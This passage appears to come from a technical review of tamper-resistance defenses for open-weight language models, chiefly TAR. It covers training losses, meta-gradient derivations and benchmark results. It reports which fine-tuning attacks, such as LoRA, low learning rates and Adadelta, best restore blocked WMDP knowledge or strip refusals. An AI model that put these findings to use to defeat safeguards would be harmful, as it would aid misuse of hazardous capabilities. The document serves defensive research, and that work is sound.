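The refusal model goes through the same loop with different data and a different loss. The simulated attackers train on the worse answers in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that pairs a better and a worse answer to each request. The defender scores the attacked model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that falls as the model assigns more probability to a refusal and less to a harmful answer. After the last update, the researchers trained the model for another 100 steps on Magpie-Align to make it better at conversation.

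| Setting | Knowledge models | Refusal model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safeguard | Random Mapping | Meta's refusal training |
| Simulated attack | 64 steps of AdamW, all weights | 64 steps of AdamW, all weights |
| Attacker's learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ or $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ or $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Outer steps | 750 | 100 |
| Outer learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
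| $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ | 4.0 (chemistry: 3.0) | 0.1 |
| $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The outer optimiser is always ScheduleFree AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule. The values of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ in the two columns aren't comparable, because they multiply different losses.

### How well the knowledge stayed blocked

The researchers attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two knowledge models in 24. Each attack ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones, and they repeated each with three random seeds. They varied the data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and some attacks used LoRA. For comparison, they put four unlearning methods without simulated attacks through the same tests. The table includes LLMU, the one that held up best on average in all three subjects. Figures are accuracy in percent:

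| Blocked subject | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | No defense | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | No defense | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | LLMU | 66.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
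| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

On biology, the four comparison methods ended up between 61.3% and 66.0%, most of the way back to the undefended model's score, while TAR was at 35.2%. On chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR stayed within four percentage points of random guessing.

Comparing TAR with another method, Max Entropy, shows how much the simulated attacks contribute. Max Entropy trains the model to be uncertain about the next token on the forget set, as TAR does with the attacked model, but it never simulates an attack. Its biology score rose from 33.2% before the fine-tuning attacks to 65.8% after them.

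The average of 35.2% describes few of the individual attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues also give the result of each one, and 18 of the 26 left the biology model at 30% or below. The other eight got much further:

| Attacks on the biology model | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|
| Adadelta optimiser (2 attacks) | 43%, 44% |
| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets (2) | 52%, 53% |
| Learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ (2) | 60%, 61% |
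| LoRA (2) | 62%, 68% |
| The other 18 | 24% to 30% |

An attacker who tried all 26 attacks would keep the model that scored 68%, only 2.5 percentage points below the undefended one. These attacks are all ordinary. LoRA is a common technique, and lowering the learning rate is an obvious thing to try when training goes badly.

The other two models held up better against the most successful attack, which reached 38% on chemistry and 36% on cybersecurity. That restored just over half of the undefended model's margin above guessing. However, some of the chemistry attacks were weak. One left all four comparison methods between 23% and 32%, so TAR's 23% on that attack does not show that it is more resistant.

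### The cost in ordinary ability

TAR lowered MMLU accuracy by 12.6 points in the biology model, 11.7 in the chemistry model and 7.5 in the cybersecurity model, an average of 10.6. The four unlearning methods each lowered it by at most about 2.5 points.

Even these figures may understate the damage, because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick the right letter. LLM-GAT, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published results for 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct covering eight unlearning methods, including TAR. Its TAR model resisted tampering best, scoring 36% on the biology questions after the most effective attack, compared with 57% for RMU, the next best. It also kept an MMLU score of 54%, nearly the same as in the original experiments. But on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversational replies out of 10, it scored 1.2, compared with 7.8 for the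 untreated model. A model with a score that low can hardly hold a conversation. Tamirisa and colleagues didn't report MT-Bench scores for their knowledge models, so we can't tell from the 10.6-point loss whether those models still write well.

The loss weight gives the defender some control over how much general ability the model loses. When the researchers trained the biology model with $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ instead of 4, it kept an MMLU score of 62.5%, and its average WMDP score after the attacks was 39.9%. The stronger setting improved resistance by 4.7 points but lowered general ability by 7.8 points. For a developer who wants people to use the model, the weaker setting looks like the better choice, although the researchers used the stronger one for their main results.

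### What each phase contributes

To separate the two phases, the researchers also trained one version of the biology model with Random Mapping alone and another with simulated attacks alone:

| Version | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
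| Both phases | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The resistance comes almost entirely from the simulated attacks. Adding Random Mapping to them improved the average score after an attack by only 0.3 points.

Without Random Mapping, however, the model scored higher before an attack (47.3%) than after one (35.5%), even though the attacks are meant to restore knowledge. This happens because the tamper-resistance loss applies only to attacked weights, so the defender never directly penalises knowledge in the model that people will download. Anyone who wanted the biology knowledge could get it by asking the unmodified model. Random Mapping addresses this by lowering the score before an attack to 28.1%.

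Random Mapping by itself also lowers the MMLU score by 7.6 points. Phase two can apparently reverse some of that drop, because the full procedure with $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ scored 62.5%, higher than Random Mapping alone. This is probably because the cross-entropy part of the retain loss keeps training the model on ordinary text.

### The model after an attack

When TAR keeps a model's WMDP score low after an attack, the model's general ability is low too. Tamirisa and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that, in preliminary experiments, models treated with many of the comparison methods kept most of their ability. They consider the collapse in ability acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's responsibility.

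Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured the collapse during the attack instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps on biology questions from WMDP and on three general tests. Averaged over the attack, the TAR model answered 8% of the biology questions and 14% of the general ones correctly. Both scores are well below random guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. When they multiplied safety by general ability, the TAR model ranked last of the eleven, behind models with no special defense. The collapse lowers TAR's rank, even though it also leaves the attacker without a useful model.

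The collapse is a problem for people who fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that such users would have to keep forget-set material out of their data, or their model might perform poorly. Because the biology forget set covers cell biology in general, a hospital or a textbook publisher could have this problem.

To check that harmless fine-tuning is still possible, they trained the biology and chemistry models on economics texts for two epochs and tested them on the two high-school economics subjects in MMLU:

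| Model | Economics before | Economics after | WMDP before | WMDP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, biology | 59.7 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| TAR, chemistry | 58.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Both models learned some economics without regaining the blocked knowledge. Without a matching run on an undefended model, it is unclear whether TAR made the learning slower or less effective.

The learning rate is also a reason for caution. The economics training used $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest rate that the simulated attackers used for the knowledge models. At the same rate, fine-tuning on biology brought the biology model back to about 60% on WMDP. The experiment therefore shows that harmless fine-tuning works at a rate where harmful fine-tuning also works, but leaves open whether a user could teach the model economics at the higher rates, where the defense is strongest.

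### Refusal

TAR did much less for refusal than for dangerous knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the refusal model on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They ran five attacks of ten epochs each, which works out at about 170 to 340 steps, and then measured the attack success rate (ASR) with prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and jailbreaks:

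| Model | MT-Bench before attack | ASR before attack | ASR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Representation Rerouting is a defense against jailbreak prompts that changes the model's hidden states on harmful requests. TAR's figure after the attacks is 61.7% in the paper's text but 63.9% in both results tables. Two other defenses, built on different base models, reached 74.5% and 78.3%.

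After an attack, the TAR model complied with nearly two-thirds of requests, 8.6 percentage points less than the original Llama model. Before any attack, it complied more than twice as often as the original. The TAR model is therefore easier to misuse with jailbreak prompts alone, and writing those prompts takes far less skill than fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues say that compliance before an attack was not a priority and suggest combining TAR with a strong safeguard such as Representation Rerouting.

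Results were much better under the simulated attacks. By the end of training, the attacked models ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every pair, throughout the 64 steps. The gap may exist because the real attacks used different conversations and ran longer, or because ranking a refusal above one particular harmful answer is easier than producing a refusal in response to a jailbreak. The published experiments don't separate the two explanations.

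*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested published TAR weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine kinds of attack. For most of them, it searched over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based partly on how specific and convincing the answers were. The worst attack raised the undefended model's score to 0.88 and the TAR model's to about 0.76.

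Part of this difference may come from weaker answers rather than more refusals. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of the drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. But the TAR model also refused more, with an average refusal score of 0.38 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model. None of the other four defended models in that comparison did noticeably better than the undefended one.

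## Computing a gradient through the simulated attack

TAR and SOPHON both compute a gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the weights the attack started from. The exact meta-gradient would also account for how the attack changes when its starting point moves, but it takes more compute. Deriving it shows what the simpler method leaves out and when the omission matters.

### The exact meta-gradient

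Suppose the defender nudges the starting weights by a tiny vector $d$. The attack now starts from $\theta_0 + d$, so its first gradient is slightly different. The Hessian $H_0$ describes the difference. It is a table with one row and one column for each weight, and each entry records how fast the slope for one weight changes as another weight grows. The first gradient changes by $H_0 d$, so after one step of gradient descent the nudge has become:

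$$d_1 = d - \alpha H_0 d = (I - \alpha H_0)\,d$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and represents the part of the nudge that simply carries over. The term $-\alpha H_0$ is the attack's response to the nudge. Each later step adds another factor, with the Hessian at that step's weights. To find the effect on the defender's loss, take the dot product of the final nudge and $\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$. Moving all the factors over to the gradient gives the exact meta-gradient:

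$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) = (I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K), \qquad H_k = \nabla^2 L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_k)$$

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derives the same product for MAML, where the Hessians and the final gradient come from the same task. In the simulated attack, the Hessians come from the attacker's loss and the final gradient from the defender's.

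The calculation runs backwards, from the last step of the attack to the first. For a model with eight billion weights, one Hessian would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which is too many to write out. Software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector without writing out the Hessian, using an additional backward pass through the network. But the defender needs one such product for every step of the attack, along with the weights from that step.

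The factors are easiest to understand one direction at a time. Along a direction with curvature $c$, the slope rises by $c$ for each unit of distance, and each attack step multiplies a nudge by $1 - \alpha c$. If the curvature is positive, as in a bowl, the nudge shrinks, because the attack moves toward the same low point from either start. If the curvature is zero, as on a straight slope, the nudge stays the same size. If the curvature is negative, as on a ridge, the nudge grows, and two attacks that start close together can end far apart.

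The factors are more complicated for Adam and AdamW, which divide a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size. Each step therefore depends on all the earlier gradients, and the derivative has to track the running averages as well as the weights. On the first step there is no history to average, so Adam moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. A tiny change to the starting weights rarely changes a sign, so it carries through this step almost unchanged and the factor is close to $I$. From the second step on, the update also depends on the sizes of the gradients, so the factor depends on the Hessian.

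### Ways to avoid the full product

Full unrolling differentiates the whole attack as one long calculation. Henderson and colleagues implemented MLAC this way with *higher*, a library for differentiating through training steps. MLAC also needs this derivative to train the simulated attacker's learning rate, which affects the loss only through the steps of the attack.

Truncation keeps only the factors from the last $m$ steps:

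$$g_m = (I - \alpha H_{K-m})\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

Backpropagating through only the last $m$ of the $K$ attack steps treats the weights at step $K-m$ as if the defender could change them directly. Setting $m = K$ gives the exact gradient, and setting $m = 1$ keeps only the last step's Jacobian from the chain-rule product.

A defender can also simulate an attack of only one step, as Booster and CTRAP do according to Zloczower and colleagues. The product then has one factor, which *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) drops to avoid computing a Hessian.

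Another option is to estimate the effect of the Hessian from two ordinary gradients. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) does this in a defense called SEAM, which doesn't simulate an attack but has a loss whose gradient also contains Hessians. The idea is to move the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along a vector $v$ and see how the gradient changes:

$$H v \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

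The paper gives an upper bound on the error of its estimate. A smaller $\epsilon$ tightens the bound, but the subtraction becomes numerically unstable if $\epsilon$ is too small. In principle, a defender could use the same method for each factor of a simulated attack, but would have to compute extra gradients at every step.

The first-order approximation drops all the factors, which is the same as setting $m = 0$:

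$$g_{\text{FO}} = \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

The simulated attack can then run as ordinary training, because the defender never differentiates through it.

Tamirisa and colleagues arrive at the same formula by a different route. They write the attacked weights as the starting weights plus a displacement:

$$\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \delta(\theta)$$

They then treat $\delta$ as fixed when they differentiate. This is a straight-through estimator, a standard way to pass a gradient through an operation that is hard to differentiate. With $\delta$ fixed, the derivative of $\theta + \delta$ with respect to $\theta$ is the identity matrix $I$, so only $\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$ remains. The same reasoning covers Adam because, as Nichol and colleagues point out, an attack with Adam still adds a series of vectors to the starting weights.

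In this view, each of the defender's updates changes $\theta$ so that the model would be safer if someone added this displacement to it. The next simulated attack produces a new displacement.

### Why the final batch should be new

With the first-order approximation, the defender learns about an attack only from gradients at the attacked weights, so the choice of text used to compute them matters. Nichol and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained a model to distinguish five characters using a few examples of each, and varied whether the batch for the final gradient could include examples from earlier steps.

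When they cycled through a single pool of examples, the method worked well for up to four inner steps, but performance dropped at five, where the final batch began to overlap with earlier ones. Drawing examples at random from the pool made the decline more gradual. With a separate pool for the final batch, performance didn't decline as they increased the number of steps or the batch size. Changing the outer step size didn't prevent the drop when batches overlapped. One explanation they suggest is that, after a few steps on an example, the model already nearly fits it, so the example's gradient contains little useful information.

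The same reasoning applies to a simulated attack. By the last step, the model has been trained on the attacker's passages, so the gradient on those passages partly reflects how well the model has memorised them. A real attacker wants knowledge that goes beyond the training text, so passages not used in the attack are a better test. TAR uses separate text for this reason. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report a run with overlapping batches, so it is unknown how much separate text helps a defense.

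### A quadratic example

A model with two weights shows how large the first-order error can be. Let the attacker's loss be a bowl that is steep along one weight and nearly flat along the other:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} c_1 (\theta_1 - a_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} c_2 (\theta_2 - a_2)^2, \qquad \alpha c_1 = 0.1, \quad \alpha c_2 = 0.001$$

Each step removes 10% of the steep weight's remaining distance to $a_1$ and 0.1% of the flat weight's remaining distance to $a_2$. After 64 steps, $0.9^{64} \approx 0.0012$ of the original distance remains for the steep weight and $0.999^{64} \approx 0.94$ for the flat one. These fractions are also the exact factors in the meta-gradient. If the defender moves the steep weight by 1 before the attack, the attack undoes all but 0.0012 of that move.

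The first-order approximation replaces both factors with 1. The table shows the resulting error for these two directions and three others:

| $\alpha c$ | Exact factor after 64 steps | First-order gradient divided by exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 850 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| −0.01 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| −0.1 | 446 | 0.002 |

The error matters because it differs between directions. If it were the same in every direction, the defender could compensate with a smaller learning rate. Suppose $\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$ is 1 for both weights. The exact gradient is then about (0.0012, 0.94), so nearly all of the defender's update should go to the flat weight. The first-order gradient is (1, 1), so half of the update goes to the other weight, which the attacker will reset.

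That effort can also reduce the model's general ability. Suppose the retain loss has a gradient of −0.5 for the steep weight, and both losses have a coefficient of 1. The first-order sum is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the defender lowers the weight. Lowering it by 0.1 raises the retain loss by about 0.05 but improves the loss after the attack by only about 0.0001. With the exact gradient, the sum is about −0.5, so the defender raises the weight instead. Updates like this one may cause some of the loss of general ability under TAR, but Tamirisa and colleagues report no run with exact gradients that could confirm it.

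Truncation helps little in the steep direction. Keeping one factor gives 0.9, keeping ten gives 0.35, and keeping 32 of the 64 gives 0.034, which is 29 times too large. To get a result no more than twice the exact value, the defender has to keep at least 58 factors, which saves almost nothing.

Two features of TAR reduce the error. First, it measures the loss at 16 points during the attack, and the factors for the early points are much closer to 1. If the gradient were equally large at every point, the exact average for the steep weight would be about 0.12, and the first-order gradient would be roughly eight times too large instead of 850 times. Second, the outer optimiser rescales each weight's update, which can cancel an error that affects a single weight consistently. But the rescaling happens only after the defender has added the retain gradient, so it can't fix the trade described above.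 It also treats each weight separately, while the steep directions of a real network combine many weights.

The first-order gradient is about 45 degrees from the exact one here, so a small enough step using it still lowers the loss after the attack. In a bowl with these learning rates, this holds for any defender's gradient. It isn't guaranteed in a neural network, where the Hessian changes from step to step and can have negative curvature.

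### No credit for slowing the attacker

The bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so the defender can't slow the attack by choosing a different starting point. In a real network, the defender may be able to. We can model this by adding a third weight $\phi$ that sets the bowl's curvature along $\theta_1$. We assume that the attacker leaves $\phi$ alone and that the defender's loss depends only on the final value of $\theta_1$. At $\alpha c_1 = 0.1$, a 64-step attack covers 99.9% of the distance to its goal. If the defender changes $\phi$ so that $\alpha c_1 = 0.01$, the attack covers only 47%.

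The exact gradient for $\phi$ is nonzero because changing $\phi$ changes $\theta_K$. But the first-order gradient for $\phi$ is zero at every setting, because it treats the attack's displacement as fixed, and changing $\phi$ then has no effect on the loss. A defender using the first-order gradient would therefore never discover that $\phi$ is useful.

A one-step attack shows the same gap in general form. Write $g_{\text{TR}}$ and $g_{\text{att}}$ for the two gradients at the starting weights, and $H_{\text{TR}}$ and $H_{\text{att}}$ for the two Hessians. For a small learning rate:

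$$L_{\text{TR}}(\theta - \alpha g_{\text{att}}) \approx L_{\text{TR}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_{\text{TR}} \cdot g_{\text{att}}$$

The defender can therefore lower its loss after the attack by increasing the dot product of the two gradients, so that the attacker's step also reduces that loss. The gradient of this dot product is $H_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{att}} + H_{\text{att}}\, g_{\text{TR}}$. The first term comes from changes in the defender's gradient and the second from changes in the attacker's. The first-order approximation keeps only the first term.

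In ordinary meta-learning this does limited harm. Nichol and colleagues show that, when both losses come from the same task, the two terms are equal on average, so the approximation keeps the right direction and halves its weight. The same holds for MLAC without its calibration step, because its outer loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. TAR's knowledge models use a different outer loss, which rewards uncertainty about the next token, so nothing makes the two terms equal. The missing term could be larger than the one that remains, or point the other way. (Nichol and colleagues add that the expansion holds only when the learning rate times the number of steps is small.)

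Even so, TAR did slow down some real attacks. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, whereas on a model treated with LLMU it took fewer than 20 steps to drop to the level where knowledge returns. When Tamirisa and colleagues reshuffled the training data, the loss plateaued for about 500 steps each time and varied after that. The displacement view suggests how TAR could slow the attacker even though it doesn't reward the defender for doing so. Over 750 updates, the defender makes the model safe under hundreds of different displacements, including those from early in each attack. If the model stays uncertain all along the attacker's path, the attack makes little progress, and the plateau is a by-product of that training.

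### Two bounds on the error

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the 2026 paper on PATCHER, tries to say how far the first-order gradient can be from the right one. It defines the relative error $\sigma$ as the length of the difference between the defender's gradient $\hat{g}$ and the exact gradient $g^*$, divided by the length of the exact gradient:

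$$\sigma = \frac{\|\hat{g} - g^*\|}{\|g^*\|}$$

If $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough step is guaranteed to lower the true loss after the attack. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the step may still lower that loss, as in the two-weight example.

The paper's first proposition concerns a defender who simulates $K_{\text{train}}$ steps and then faces a real attack of $K_{\text{test}}$ steps, at least as many. Both attacks use plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate. $M_{\text{att}}$ and $M_{\text{TR}}$ are upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's loss. Between the two stopping points, the attacker's gradient is at most $G$ times as long as the defender's. Then, for a sufficiently small learning rate:

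$$\sigma \le \alpha \big( M_{\text{att}} K_{\text{test}} + M_{\text{TR}}\, G\, (K_{\text{test}} - K_{\text{train}}) \big) + O(\alpha^2)$$

The term with $K_{\text{test}} - K_{\text{train}}$ shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer, which is the paper's theoretical argument for simulating more steps. The other term comes from ignoring the Hessians. It depends on the length of the real attack, and simulating more steps does not reduce it.

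The notation $O(\alpha^2)$ hides everything that becomes negligible as the learning rate approaches zero while the number of steps stays fixed. The proof also gives the complete bound:

$$\sigma \le (1 - \alpha M_{\text{att}})^{-K_{\text{test}}}\,(1 - \alpha M_{\text{TR}} G)^{-(K_{\text{test}} - K_{\text{train}})} - 1$$

Applying both versions to a single direction of the quadratic example shows when the short one is reliable. The real and simulated attacks here both last 64 steps:

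| Direction | Short bound, without $O(\alpha^2)$ | Complete bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ($\alpha M_{\text{att}} = 0.001$) | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Steep ($\alpha M_{\text{att}} = 0.1$) | 6.4 | 847 | 847 |

The two agree in the flat direction, but in the steep direction the short bound is too low by a factor of more than 100. If the defender simulates only 32 of the 64 steps, and $\alpha M_{\text{TR}} G$ is also 0.1, the complete bound rises from 847 to about 24,700. Simulating a longer attack tightens the bound, but even 847 is far too large to guarantee anything.

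In a bowl, if an attack covers a fraction $f$ of the distance to its goal in some direction, the exact factor is $1 - f$ and the approximation's relative error is $f/(1-f)$. The error is below 1 only if the attack has covered less than half the distance. The approximation is therefore accurate in directions where the attack has made little progress and poor in those where it has nearly finished.

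It is hard to say which case applies to a language model, partly because the theoretical analysis doesn't estimate the curvature for any actual model. PATCHER's standard test attack runs for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The product of the two is 0.02, so the short bound would stay below 1 as long as the curvature was under 50. But the proof assumes plain gradient descent, while PATCHER simulates its attacks with AdamW, which divides by the recent size of the gradient. For a weight whose gradients are typically around $10^{-4}$, this raises the effective learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to about 0.1, and the product to about 200.

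The second proposition concerns reuse. PATCHER saves computation by keeping one displacement for $k$ updates of the defended model instead of simulating a new attack each time. With simulated and real attacks of equal length $K$, the bound is:

$$\sigma \le \big[(1 - \alpha M_{\text{att}})^{-K} - 1\big] + \alpha^2 M_{\text{att}} M_{\text{TR}}\, K k + O(\alpha^3)$$

The part in brackets is again the error from ignoring the Hessians. Reuse adds a term with $\alpha^2$, which should matter less when the learning rate is small. This is roughly right in the flat direction, with $\alpha M_{\text{TR}}$ also at 0.001. Reusing a displacement 200 times raises the complete bound from 0.066 to 0.082, and reusing it 1,000 times raises it to 0.20. In the steep direction, with both products at 0.1, the proposition's conditions fail after a single reuse, so it gives no bound.

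The bowl example shows why. If the defender moves the steep weight by 1 and keeps the old displacement, the attacked weight also appears to move by 1, but a new attack would cancel all but 0.0012 of the move. While the displacement stays fixed, the defender can record steady progress that the next simulated attack will wipe out. PATCHER's experiments are consistent with a limit on how often the displacement can be reused. Results were similar for 200 and 500 reuses, but at 1,000 the attack success rate was higher on all three test sets.

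### Would exact gradients give better defenses?

Meta-learning offers the only direct comparisons. Finn and colleagues ran MAML with and without second derivatives on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, and Nichol and colleagues used the same code and settings to add first-order results for Omniglot. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Task | Exact | First-order |
|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 1 example of each | 48.70 | 48.07 |
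| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 5 examples of each | 63.11 | 63.15 |
| Omniglot, 5 classes, 1 example of each | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example of each | 95.8 | 89.4 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples of each | 98.9 | 97.9 |

Dropping the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster and changed the score by at most one point in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the Omniglot task with 20 classes and one example of each, it lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the approximation can hurt performance even in the setting researchers developed it for.

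Finn and colleagues suggest that leaving out the second-derivative term works because networks built from ReLU units, a simple kind of artificial neuron, are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are often close to zero. This explanation doesn't extend well to a long attack, because the gradient shrinks as the attack approaches the lowest point of its loss, and that can't happen along a path without curvature. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives conditions under which the missing term doesn't affect convergence, but its theory is about MAML, where both loops pursue the same goal.

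Another result from outside safety research is less favourable to the first-order approximation. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) uses meta-learning to train networks that plan delivery routes. With first-order updates, performance could fluctuate during training, possibly because the updates deviated from the exact gradient. The paper therefore starts training with second derivatives and switches to first-order updates later. A defender with a small model could try the same schedule.

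Exact and first-order gradients haven't been compared directly in defenses against fine-tuning. MLAC used exact gradients and SOPHON and TAR used first-order ones, but the three also differ in their models, tasks and losses, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama, but this version doesn't settle the question either, because they describe its loss but not how they computed its gradient.

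Exact gradients might not work better than first-order ones. Where an attack succeeds completely, the exact factor is close to zero. This correctly reflects that small changes to the starting weights won't help, but it leaves the defender with almost no gradient to follow. The first-order gradient still changes the weights, and after many updates the model may reach a region where the attack behaves differently. Negative curvature causes the opposite problem. At $\alpha c = -0.1$, the exact factor after 64 steps is 446, so one such direction could outweigh the others and the retain gradient.

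A small experiment could provide the first real evidence on whether exact gradients protect a model better than first-order gradients. Researchers could train BERT-tiny once with each method, using the same loss and the same 16-step attacks, and then run the 1,000-step attacks from the MLAC study on both models.

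## Choosing what to optimise after the simulated attack

Training lowers the defender's loss in the easiest way, which may not be the way the defender intended. MLAC, for example, needed its calibration step because a model could otherwise raise its loss just by swapping two labels. Every loss that a defender can apply to the attacked model has a similar shortcut, and some shortcuts do more damage than others.

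### Raising the attacker's loss or the model's uncertainty

To block knowledge, the defender can try to raise the attacker's own loss or to make the attacked model uncertain. Write $p(v)$ for the probability that the attacked model gives to token $v$, and $c$ for the token that actually comes next in the forget-set text. The defender minimises one of these:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = \log p(c), \qquad L_{\text{ent}} = \sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

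The first loss is the negative cross-entropy, as in MLAC. It has no lower limit, because $\log p(c)$ keeps falling as $p(c)$ approaches zero, so training can diverge. The second is the negative entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and lowest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a passage begins "Penicillin comes from a" and the model can choose only between "mould", "plant", "virus" and "mineral". The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the score of "mould" shows how hard each loss pushes that score down. It is $1 - p(c)$ for $L_{\text{CE}}$ and $p(c)(\log p(c) + H)$ for $L_{\text{ent}}$, where $H$ is the entropy:

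| Attacked model | Probability of "mould" | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Push from $L_{\text{CE}}$ | Push from $L_{\text{ent}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Uncertain | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Certain of "plant" | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

A defender who maximises entropy would prefer the second model, and one who maximises cross-entropy would prefer the third, which has the highest loss. The third model is a poor result, though, because it may still hold the information that the defender wanted to remove, as may the SOPHON classifier that scored far below chance.

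The last two columns also show that maximising cross-entropy has almost no effect where the attack has succeeded and the strongest effect where it has already failed. This may explain the results Tamirisa and colleagues got when they trained TAR with each loss for 750 updates. With cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in the later ones. With entropy, it eventually stayed high throughout the attack. They had capped the cross-entropy to prevent divergence, but a cap only removes the effect once the loss is high and doesn't strengthen it where the model knows the answer.

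The effect of the entropy loss also lasted beyond the length of the simulated attacks. In a 1,000-step attack on the finished biology model, the entropy stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps, three times as long as the longest attack in training.

SOPHON's two losses push harder in the first row of the table, at 0.99 for the inverse cross-entropy and 0.74 for the uniform loss. The inverse cross-entropy still permits a confidently wrong answer, but the uniform loss has the same ideal result as entropy. The Llama version of SOPHON used only the inverse cross-entropy, so we can't infer from its failure how well the uniform loss would work.

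Maximising entropy also allows a shortcut, because a model that produces noise on every subject after an attack has high entropy on the forget set. The collapse in general ability under TAR is consistent with this shortcut. High entropy also does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

### Keeping refusals with a preference loss

For refusal, the defender wants the attacked model to give a particular kind of answer, and uncertainty about the next token doesn't achieve that. TAR uses the DPO loss here. Let $y^+$ be a refusal of request $x$, $y^-$ a harmful answer to it, and $\theta'$ the attacked weights. The loss compares the attacked model with a fixed reference model, which in TAR is the original Llama model:

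$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

$\Delta$ measures how far the attacked model has shifted toward the refusal, compared with the reference, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to that shift. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With no shift, $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training on harmful answers makes $\Delta$ negative and raises the loss.

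The gradient is more useful than that of $L_{\text{CE}}$ because it is largest where the attack has succeeded and shrinks once the model clearly favours the refusal. The defender's updates therefore come mostly from the steps where the attack is working.

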